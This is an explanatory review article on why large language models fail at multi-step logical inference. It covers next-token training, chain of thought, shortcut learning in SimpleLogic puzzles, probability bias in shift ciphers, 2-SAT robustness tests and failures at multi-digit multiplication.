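# Logical reasoning failures in large language models: why next-token training yields brittle multi-step inference

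## How language models are trained, and what counts as a reasoning failure

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to answer questions, write essays and produce code. The same models work on logic puzzles and mathematical proofs, where one false step can ruin the result. Their failures have often looked strange. For example, a model may solve a hard problem but miss an easy one, or solve a problem and then get it wrong when somebody changes the names in it. Many researchers blame the training. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing texts, and these researchers think the models learn which words tend to follow one another in a deduction, and so can imitate one without being able to carry it out. Testing this hypothesis requires some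 knowledge of what the training consists of and a definition of failure.

### Predicting the next token

Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a short syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

> All whales are mammals. All mammals breathe air. Therefore all whales breathe air.

Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. After reading the text through the last "breathe", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "air".

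Most current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network design from 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. After the last layer, the network outputs its probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The stack has the same number of layers whether the next token is trivial or settles a long proof, which limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence before it produces an output. This limit matters for logic because following a chain of premises is much like checking whether a route connects two points on a map. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), no transformer of fixed depth can solve that problem for inputs of every length, if standard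 conjectures of complexity theory hold. A transformer can solve it if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

The limit on the depth of computation in a single pass has loosened slightly. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs part of its network repeatedly within a pass. But a limit seems to remain, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's, in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*.

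To train a model, developers take a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and adjust the network's parameters so as to raise this sum:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and developers add up these terms over the whole training collection. Suppose that, in the conclusion of the syllogism, the model gives "whales" a probability of 0.9, "breathe" 0.5 and "air" 0.99. The product is about 0.45 and the natural logarithms sum to about −0.81. "Breathe" alone contributes −0.69, so training adjusts the model most strongly toward predicting that word. The sum does not measure whether the argument is valid, because each term depends only on the probability of the correct token and not on how the model computed it.

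During this training the model always predicts from the correct text, a method called teacher forcing. Even if it put most of its probability on "swim" where the text has "breathe", the next prediction would still start from "breathe". In use there is no correct text to start from, so the program picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. In this process, called autoregressive generation, a bad choice stays in the input for everything that follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, object that critics use "next-token prediction" for both processes and so confuse two different ways of failing. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2, learned to predict several tokens ahead as well as the next one, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025).

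### Written steps and rewards

A chain of thought is text that a model writes between the question and its answer. The method dates from 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), researchers found that year that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked them to think "step by step". For the syllogism, the chain might read "whales are mammals, and mammals breathe air, so whales do too". Writing these steps adds computation because each token becomes input for the next forward pass. A result that emerged only in the last layer is then available to the first layer of the next pass, and a model that writes a hundred tokens gets a hundred passes in sequence. Developers trained reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write these chains without being asked.

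Much of that further training is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes whole attempts at a problem, and a program checks the outcome, such as whether the code runs or a proof checker accepts the proof. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Unlike in teacher forcing, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, and the reward depends on the result rather than on resemblance to human writing. In the simplest version, nobody grades the steps, so an attempt that reaches the right number through a false step gets the same reward as a sound one. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes how developers first train such models on many written examples of reasoning and only then apply reinforcement learning. An explanation of how a 2026 reasoning model was made therefore has to include both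 the rewards and next-token training, which accounts for most of the text the model learned from.

### Deduction, failure and brittleness

A deduction is an inference whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, whether or not the premises are in fact true. "All whales are mammals; all mammals speak French; therefore all whales speak French" is a deduction, even though its second premise is false. Language models can make the mistake of accepting a conclusion that is true but unsupported by the premises. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reasoned step by step from premises about some mammals not being birds and accepted the conclusion "No birds are cows".

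Psychologists call the tendency to accept arguments because their conclusions are believable the content effect. A 2026 competition for language-processing systems measured it with 960 syllogisms, which the organisers labelled for validity and believability and balanced across the four combinations. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), systems scored higher for combining accuracy with a low content effect. A system that accepts whatever sounds true does well on half of such a set and badly on the other half, a pattern that an ordinary accuracy figure on everyday syllogisms would not show.

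In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the broadest survey of these errors, Song, Han and Goodman count as a failure any response that departs significantly from "expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". They separate outright failure, where the model does badly at a task, from unstable success. Outright failures are either fundamental, meaning that they stem from the design of the models and appear across many tasks, or limited to one domain. Unstable success is harder to notice because the model scores adequately until someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question or the name of a character. The survey's definition of failure is broad enough to include a wrong date in an otherwise sound argument, even though no inference went wrong, so for questions about deduction the clause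 on logical coherence is the most relevant part.

People usually call a model brittle if it is correct on one form of a problem and wrong on another that needs the same inference. Højer formalizes this idea with two conditions. Let t be any change to a text x that preserves its logic, such as replacing "whales" with "dolphins" throughout. The model is stable if the total variation distance between its next-token probabilities for x and t(x) never exceeds some small number ε. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens, after making the same word replacement in the output for x. The second condition, correctness, requires the model to give y a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever y follows from x by a given rule, such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B").

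Both numbers are needed, because a model that calls every argument valid is perfectly stable but wrong about every invalid one. The second condition can also penalize a model that has made no mistake, such as one that divides its probability between "air" and "oxygen" when both are acceptable endings to a sentence. In practice, most experimenters compare the share of correct answers before and after a change, which is cruder but avoids this problem.

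Brittleness is weaker evidence that models can't reason than it first appears, because human reasoning is brittle too. People's performance on logic problems depends heavily on the content of the problems, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds close human analogues for many of the failures that critics cite as proof that models do not "really" reason. Anyone who infers from a content effect that a model cannot deduce has to explain why the same inference doesn't apply to people. Brittleness does show that the procedure behind the answers responds to something other than logical form.

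### The accusation and the chain-rule defence

Højer argues that what looks like reasoning in a language model is a regularity learned from its data, with no guarantee of consistency. The model maps a text of bounded length to probabilities for the next token, and its training objective rewards matching the statistics of existing text but "does not enforce global invariances or logical implications". *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) similarly argues that next-token training fits local co-occurrence of tokens rather than the rules it should fit. In their survey, Song and colleagues report that some researchers blame the objective for weaknesses in working memory, in suppressing habitual responses and in switching between rules, because it favours completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. Others cited in the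 survey blame the attention mechanism, which spreads its focus too thinly on complex tasks, or the models' lack of experience in a physical world. The survey collects these explanations from separate studies and does not test them against each other.

Højer's description of a language model as a mapping from bounded texts to next-token probabilities cannot by itself rule out deduction. A program that checks syllogisms without error and prints "valid" or "invalid" also fits that description, with all of the probability on one word. But Højer is still right that nothing in the training objective guarantees that a model will learn such a procedure.

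Defenders of next-token prediction start from the chain rule of probability. The probability of any response r = r₁, r₂, …, rₙ to a prompt p is exactly a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Every distribution over texts therefore has a next-token predictor that reproduces it. A predictor defined by the factors on the right, generating token by token, produces each response with the correct probability. If the distribution contains only flawless proofs, so does the predictor's output. Producing text one token at a time therefore does not in itself prevent logical reasoning, and the popular dismissal of these systems as mere next-word predictors fails as an argument.

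But the theorem proves only that a suitable predictor exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who present the defence with some sympathy, point out that it covers only expressive power and assumes a predictor with enough memory and computation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformer with a given number of layers can implement the predictor, or that training will find it.

The whale example shows how training could fail to produce reasoning. One possible network predicts "air" because "air" usually follows "breathe", while another combines the two premises. Both give the correct token a high probability, so the training sum on this text is similar for both. Their predictions differ only on a syllogism with an unusual premise, such as one in which mammals speak French. The chain rule guarantees that the second kind of predictor exists, but not that training will produce it. Which kind a model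 becomes depends on the data and on which is easier to learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters. A collection with enough odd syllogisms would penalise the first network. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small path-finding task on which trained models fitted the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones of the same kind.

Even a model that learned the distribution of its training texts perfectly would reproduce the fallacies people write in them. If a tenth of the texts containing a particular invalid argument go on to endorse it, the model would endorse it one time in ten.

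By the summer of 2026, the dispute had narrowed to how reasoning models produce their results. Quanta Magazine found nobody who denied that the models produce correct and significant results, and that May a general-purpose model from OpenAI had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, holds that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He says they improve fastest in code and mathematics because a program can verify the results there. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that written reasoning improves accuracy but warns that the text may not reflect what happens inside the network. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls an earlier set of negative results from Apple wrong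 and attributes them to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings on small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are trade secrets.

The claim that language models perform "approximate retrieval" is difficult to refute as it stands. If a process can retrieve and recombine well enough to solve an open problem, its solution is hard to distinguish from one produced by reasoning. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing a problem's familiar wording while keeping the required inference the same, and by studying small models whose training data they control.

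### Five candidate causes

The training objective is only one possible cause of a reasoning failure, and a single wrong answer is usually consistent with several causes. These causes differ in what should fix the failure.

1. Shortcuts in the data. Some surface feature predicts the answer in the training texts, as "breathe" predicts "air", so the model never has to use the premises. New wording should expose the shortcut, and training data that break the correlation should weaken it.

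2. Supervision lost through teacher forcing. The correct earlier tokens make the later ones easy to predict, and those later tokens then stop teaching the model anything about how to find the whole solution. More data of the same kind will not help, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, even in unlimited supply. A change in what the model has to predict, or in what order, might.

3. Limited depth of one forward pass. The problem takes more consecutive operations than the layers allow. If so, a model that fails when it must answer at once should succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

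4. Compounding error. Each step is reliable, but the answer has so many steps that one of them probably fails. This is a fault in carrying out a plan, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a program which detects errors and backtracks could repair it. No such program can rescue a model that never learned to predict the right step in the first place.

5. Faulty tests. The answer key is wrong, the problem has no solution, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer over its format. Correcting the test then removes the failure, with no change to the model at all.

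## Rule-based deduction and shift ciphers: when answers follow statistics instead of the rule

Two groups tested the association argument before reasoning models existed, one with small logic puzzles and the other with shift ciphers, which children use. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the experiments are still unusually clean because an exact rule determines the answer to each task, regardless of statistics.

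### Logic puzzles whose answers leak

For *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that generates SimpleLogic, a family of puzzles about a person called Alice. Each puzzle has some facts ("Alice is tender"), some if-then rules ("If shiny and proud, then combative") and a question, such as whether Alice is dull. The answer is True if the facts and rules prove it, and False otherwise. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and needs at most six steps of deduction.

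A procedure called forward chaining solves all of these puzzles. It starts with a list of the facts, finds every rule whose conditions are already proved, adds their conclusions to the list, and repeats until nothing new appears.

The experiment used BERT, an early transformer. Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can carry out forward chaining. They chose the parameters by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of the procedure. A BERT with n layers can then solve any SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. Their hand-built network, with the standard BERT architecture, solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. The limited depth of a forward pass therefore can't explain a failure on six-step puzzles.

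Next they trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles generated in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The answer-first method assigns True or False to each adjective at random and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle in the family. The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method and held some back for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of deduction steps.

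| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both kinds of puzzle did not fix the problem. The resulting model scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random, when the researchers slightly adjusted the answer-first method so that puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs.

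A small example shows how the answer to such a puzzle can leak. Suppose Alice is kind, the question is whether she is calm, and there are four possible rules:

1. If kind, then brave.
2. If brave, then calm.
3. If kind, then tall.
4. If tall, then calm.

Rules 1 and 2 together prove that Alice is calm, and so do rules 3 and 4. There are sixteen possible selections of these four rules, and each makes a puzzle. The answer is always False with no rules or one, True in two of the six cases with two rules, and always True with three or four, because at least one of the two pairs must be complete. A model that counts the rules and answers True for three or more gets 14 of the 16 puzzles right without using the rules' content. But it will also answer True when given "if calm, then kind", "if calm, then brave" and "if calm, then tall", which don't prove that Alice is calm.

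The number of rules also helps predict the answer in SimpleLogic as a whole, because an extra rule can complete a proof but never break one. Among the rule-first puzzles, half of those with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also help predict the answer.

To check that BERT used the count, the researchers built a balanced training set in which True and False were equally common at every count up to 80 rules. The accuracy of the model trained on the original rule-first puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when the six-step puzzles came from the balanced set. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step answer-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original model. So the count explains part of the failure, and other features presumably explain much of the rest.

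Removing those other features as well requires generating many more puzzles. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some feature are True, where p is more than a half. To balance them, you have to discard True puzzles until the two groups are equal, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the puzzles with that feature. You therefore need to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles to begin with. Puzzles with 15 facts were True 90.8% of the time, which makes the factor about 5.5. For puzzles that also had an average rule length in a certain narrow range, the share was 97.5% and the factor 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raised the share to 99.1% and the factor to about 56. These calculations cover only three features that people happened to think of.

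Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. This seems right for six-step puzzles but too sweeping for two-step ones, where the model trained on rule-first puzzles scored more than 99% on both kinds. The experiment is also weaker evidence about next-token training than it may appear, because the researchers trained BERT to output one label per puzzle, not to predict the next token of a text. The shortcut came from the data and a training signal that depended only on the answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final True or False answer could also teach a model to count rules.

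### A cipher that ignores probability

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, came closer to testing next-token training itself. They reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should favor it even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z.

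To decode the word "bjy" in a cipher with a shift of 13, you move each letter back 13 places, which is the same as moving it forward 13, since the alphabet has 26 letters. B is the 2nd letter and becomes the 15th, O. J is the 10th and becomes the 23rd, W. Y is the 25th and becomes the 12th, L. The word is "owl". If the cipher text had been "bja", the last letter would have become N and the word "own". You don't need to know which of the two words is more common to decode either one.

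When GPT-4 had to decode a sentence that read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own". The researchers explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher text, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every candidate except the correct one, so the second has no influence. But suppose a network is slightly unsure of the last letter, and the first factor is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own". If "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" after "a bridge of their", the product for "own" is about eleven times larger. McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's errors should look as if it performed this multiplication, not that it actually does.

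The researchers tested the prediction on three sets of sentences. The first set contained probable sentences from a news site. For the second they swapped some words for unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and for the third they shuffled the words of the second set ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded sentences were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference had to come from the answers. In a separate test they changed one word of each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in the owl example. GPT-4 produced the plausible word more often than the correct one.

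Accuracy also depended on how common the shift was. A shift of 13 is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and explanations of ciphers often begin with a shift of 1. On probable sentences, GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with 3 and about 50% with 13. It scored below 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. In one failure, GPT-4 was given a shift-10 sentence about a university professor and returned the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

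GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a thousand test words correctly, so its cipher errors probably don't come from reading tokens instead of letters. The pattern also appeared outside ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and the first appears in web text about 150 times as often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order appear about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%, which makes it hard to attribute the gap for words to the difficulty of sorting backwards.

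McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible, and in most tests they had the model answer without writing out steps. They also had no comparison model trained on the same data with a different objective. The models' lower accuracy on rare ciphers needs no special explanation, since any learner does worse on what it has seldom practised. The pull toward probable answers points more specifically to next-token training. But by the researchers' own argument, this pull should weaken as a model becomes more certain of the rule, a prediction that later work could test.

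### Written steps, and then o1

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 a worked example in the prompt and had it decode words one letter at a time. The words were seven-letter strings, from ordinary ones like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw", encoded with every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without writing out these steps, and averaged 32% with them. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the kind of inference the cipher requires.

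GPT-4's accuracy on letters fell as the amount of counting grew. A shift of n takes n steps backward or 26 − n forward, and accuracy depended on the smaller of the two, much as it would if each step had some chance of going wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and all must succeed, a seven-letter word comes out right 81% of the time with a shift of 3 and 43% with a shift of 12. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, where this pattern predicts the worst result, which suggests memory of a common cipher. Accuracy also depended on how probable the word was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70 of 100 probable words right and 26 of 100 improbable ones.

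The written steps show that this last difference arose when GPT-4 assembled its final answer. It wrote all seven letters correctly for only 16 of the 100 probable words and 16 of the 100 improbable ones, but it turned a wrong string of letters into the right word for 55 of the probable words and only 19 of the improbable ones. The same tendency also caused errors. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 spelled out 21 of the 100 improbable strings correctly and then gave a different final answer for 14 of them. Writing out the letters still helped. When Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell back to roughly what it had been without any steps.

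OpenAI's o1 was an obvious model to test next, because its training had rewarded correct answers as well as likely text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version the cipher sentences. It decoded 92% of the most probable ones and 47% of the least probable, far more than GPT-4's 51% and 13%. But the gap between probable and improbable sentences was wider for o1, at 45 points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

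For o1, the penalty for rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy and from the first letters with 100%, whereas GPT-4 had scored 3% and 76%. Still, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version. And when McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by choosing only words that begin with "i", o1 again did worse in reverse order than in alphabetical order. They suggested that a model might avoid the bias by using Python code for such tasks, since running code doesn't involve judging what is likely.

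### Satisfiability problems and long chains in 2026

More recent tests ask whether reasoning models can keep track of many constraints together. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used a type of problem called 2-SAT. It consists of clauses that each offer two alternatives, at least one of which must hold, and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Here is a small one:

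- Either A is false or B is true.
- Either A is false or B is false.
- Either A is true or C is true.
- Either A is true or C is false.

If A is true, B has to be both true and false, and if A is false, the same happens to C. No assignment works, so the problem is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable 2-SAT problem contains a loop like this, in which a statement implies its own negation and vice versa. The researchers could therefore set the length of the loop, add irrelevant clauses or shuffle the order, and always know the right answer.

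The researchers tested six open-weight reasoning models and one non-reasoning model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On unsatisfiable problems with five clauses, Qwen3-Next-80B was right every time and GPT-OSS-120B was right 92% of the time. With 100 clauses, they scored 77% and 40%. Two smaller models, both versions of Phi-4-reasoning, fell to zero, partly because the researchers counted answers that hit the length limit as wrong. This happened in 15% and 31% of the two models' answers overall, but never with GPT-OSS-120B.

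The models tended to err by answering "satisfiable". The reasoning models gave that answer for between 10.5% and 34% of the unsatisfiable problems, and Llama did so for 88%. A model with this bias can be right about satisfiable problems without solving them, so the researchers also asked for an assignment and checked it. In one family of satisfiable problems with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B answered "satisfiable" every time but gave a working assignment 8% of the time.

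The association argument may partly explain these results. A preference for one answer regardless of the clauses is a statistical habit, and Llama's results seem to show little else. But the reasoning models did well on short problems of the same kind, so they could find contradictions, and "satisfiable" is a reasonable guess after a long search finds none. The effects of wording were also mixed. Recasting the clauses as guest lists, team assignments or lighting rules made little difference, which is unexpected if models react to familiar phrases. Turning them into detective, spy or heist stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points, but such stories also make the clauses harder to extract. Shuffling the clauses affected accuracy even though it doesn't change the logic, and in one family it helped.

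In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested plain deduction in sixteen open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The puzzles, which closely resemble SimpleLogic, give a chain of rules of the form "if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂", with random labels, and ask about the last link. Most models scored at or near 100% on chains of 128 steps. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted the middle of a five-step chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct, the seven models without reasoning training scored essentially zero, while the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

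Both halves of this result are weaker than they look. The correct answer to every question about an intact chain was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the chains and 0% on the contradictions, which is almost exactly how the seven models without reasoning training did. They also had only 128 tokens per answer, too few to write out 128 steps. Three of the seven did worse when the researchers added irrelevant rules, so at least those three were not answering "True" automatically. On the contradictions, the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises prove everything, so "True" is a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both problems. SimpleLogic shows why the first one matters, since the answer to every question about an intact chain can be predicted without any reasoning.

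These are small or medium-sized open models, and the best commercial systems are well ahead of them. In the autumn of 2026, people were using those systems to solve ciphers much harder than a shift of 13. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Carter Church took six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809. It had gone undeciphered for more than 200 years. Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) also reported the result.

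In the shift-cipher tests, GPT-4 had the rule and an example of its use, and still failed on most shifts. The Napoleonic letter came without the rule, and breaking a cipher like that normally means proposing a key, testing it against the text and revising it many times. It is hard to see how a system could do this just by recalling similar texts. But the letter does not show that the preference for probable text has gone away, because codebreakers rely on the same preference when they judge a key to be right by whether the output reads like sensible French. The owl sentence was difficult for GPT-4 because its answer was not sensible, unlike most of what generals write.

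### Does following a statistic rule out reasoning?

According to the association argument, a model is not applying a rule if its accuracy depends on something the rule ignores. As with brittleness, people are the obvious counterexample. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared language models with human participants on three kinds of logic problem. Both groups showed the content effect on syllogisms, and both did better on realistic versions of the Wason selection task. In the abstract version of that task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and you must say which ones to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people fail to choose the correct cards, A and 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be of legal age, although the logic is the same.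 On the third kind of problem, very simple inferences, content made only a modest difference to either group.

The comparison with people is a good response to the owl sentence example, since a tired human proofreader might also get it wrong. It is a much weaker response to the cipher results, where GPT-4 scored 76% with a shift of 3 but 2% with a shift of 2, because a person who can count back three letters can also count back two.

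Accuracy once the statistic stops helping should also be compared with the score from guessing. BERT dropped to 57% on six-step puzzles of the unfamiliar kind, where guessing scores 50%, so it had learned little about long deductions apart from the statistics. Guessing would score zero on strings like "xcbrouw", but GPT-4 spelled out 21 of 100 such strings correctly with a shift of 4, a rare cipher that it can hardly have memorised for nonsense words. It was applying the rule, though badly, and then usually replaced the result with a different one.

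## Multiplying numbers of several digits

Most digits of a product depend on many digits of both factors, whereas each letter of a shift cipher's output depends on only one letter of the input. Multiplication therefore tests whether a model can combine results as well as apply a rule. The procedure that children learn works for numbers of any length, but in 2023 GPT-4 got two in five products of three-digit numbers wrong. Researchers have since found part of the reason by training small networks only on multiplication.

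### Which digits are hard

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero. In 47 × 86, a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, while b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 8. For each position k in the product, add up the products of all pairs of digits whose positions sum to k:

sₖ = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k

Then add the carry from the position before, rₖ₋₁, which is zero at the start. The last digit of the result is the output digit cₖ, and whatever stands in front of it is the new carry:

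cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

| Position k | Products of digits | sₖ | sₖ plus carry | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 | 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output digits give 4042.

In 47 × 86 = 4,042, the last digit depends only on the 7 and the 6. The 4 and the 8 narrow the first digit to 3 or 4, because a number in the forties times a number in the eighties lies between 3,200 and 4,361. Of the hundred such products, 78 begin with a 3 and 22, including this one, with a 4. The tens digit is much harder to guess because it depends on all four input digits. For example, replacing 47 with 37 gives 3,182, which keeps the last digit but changes the tens digit from 4 to 8.

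The middle digits of a product get harder to compute as the numbers get longer. When you multiply two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen products of digits, which involve all eight input digits. The leading digit also depends on all eight, but the smaller terms seldom change it.

A language model that writes numbers in the usual order also has to write the leading digits before it has written anything that would help with the carries. Song and colleagues list reversing the digits among the proposed remedies, since the model then produces the least significant digits first, as people do when multiplying on paper.

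### GPT-3 and 1.8 million products

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiplication to test whether models can combine steps they can perform individually. They represented each long multiplication as a computation graph, in which each value is a point with arrows leading to it from the values used to compute it. They used the graph to measure how many steps a problem needs and to check each intermediate value in a model's written work.

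ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%, but both fell to almost zero on larger ones. To rule out lack of practice, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, with numbers of up to three digits by three digits, or four digits by two. GPT-3 became almost perfect on products of these sizes that had been held back for testing, but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when the training texts spelled out long multiplication step by step. Training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, at a cost of about $90,000, didn't help either.

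Training a model on multiplication problems of every size is impractical. The researchers estimate that covering all products up to five digits by five would take 9.1 billion examples and cost $12 million in training, or $700 million if the examples included written steps.

They also tested whether multi-digit tokens caused the problem by training another model, GPT-2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million products of up to four digits by four. It failed on three-digit products. GPT-3 had failed on problems larger than those in its training data, but GPT-2-XL failed on a size that was in its training data, so a lack of similar examples can't explain its failure.

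Models often got part of an answer right, and Dziri and colleagues predicted which part using relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an output digit, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The ratio is 1 if X determines the digit and 0 if X gives no information about it. For three-digit factors, the two last digits determine the last digit of the product, so the ratio is 1. The two first digits have a ratio of 0.79 for the first digit of the product but only 0.09 for the second. Consistent with this, the models got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole answer. However, Song and colleagues cite a study in which models found the first digit of a product but failed on the last, which is easier by this measure. Something else must also matter, perhaps the order in which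 a model writes the digits.

Dziri and colleagues' main claim is that the models solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching". On this account, a model joins together pieces of calculations it saw written out in training, without using a general procedure. For each value in a model's written work, the researchers counted how often that value, together with everything leading up to it, occurred in the training data. These pieces occurred more often for problems the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. The researchers also tested four-digit by two-digit problems, which were missing from the training data, and found that 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one faulty step.

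The first finding is only a correlation. A model that really carried out long multiplication, with occasional slips, would also do better on steps it had practised often, and easy steps such as multiplying by zero are common. The faulty steps are better evidence, because they suggest that the answer didn't depend on all the written work. But the researchers counted any value missing from their reference calculation as an error, so some of these may have been harmless departures from the expected layout. Compounding error predicts that accuracy will decline gradually as the numbers get larger, which doesn't seem to match GPT-3's near-perfect accuracy followed by collapse. That pattern does fit subgraph matching, but it would also fit a model that had learned the procedure only for the digit positions in its training.

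### What standard training fails to find

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the cause in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers and four attention heads. They trained it on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order. After standard next-token training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% of new products right. A network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

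They then trained the same small network by implicit chain of thought, in which the training texts at first include the working. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48 + 360, with a running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

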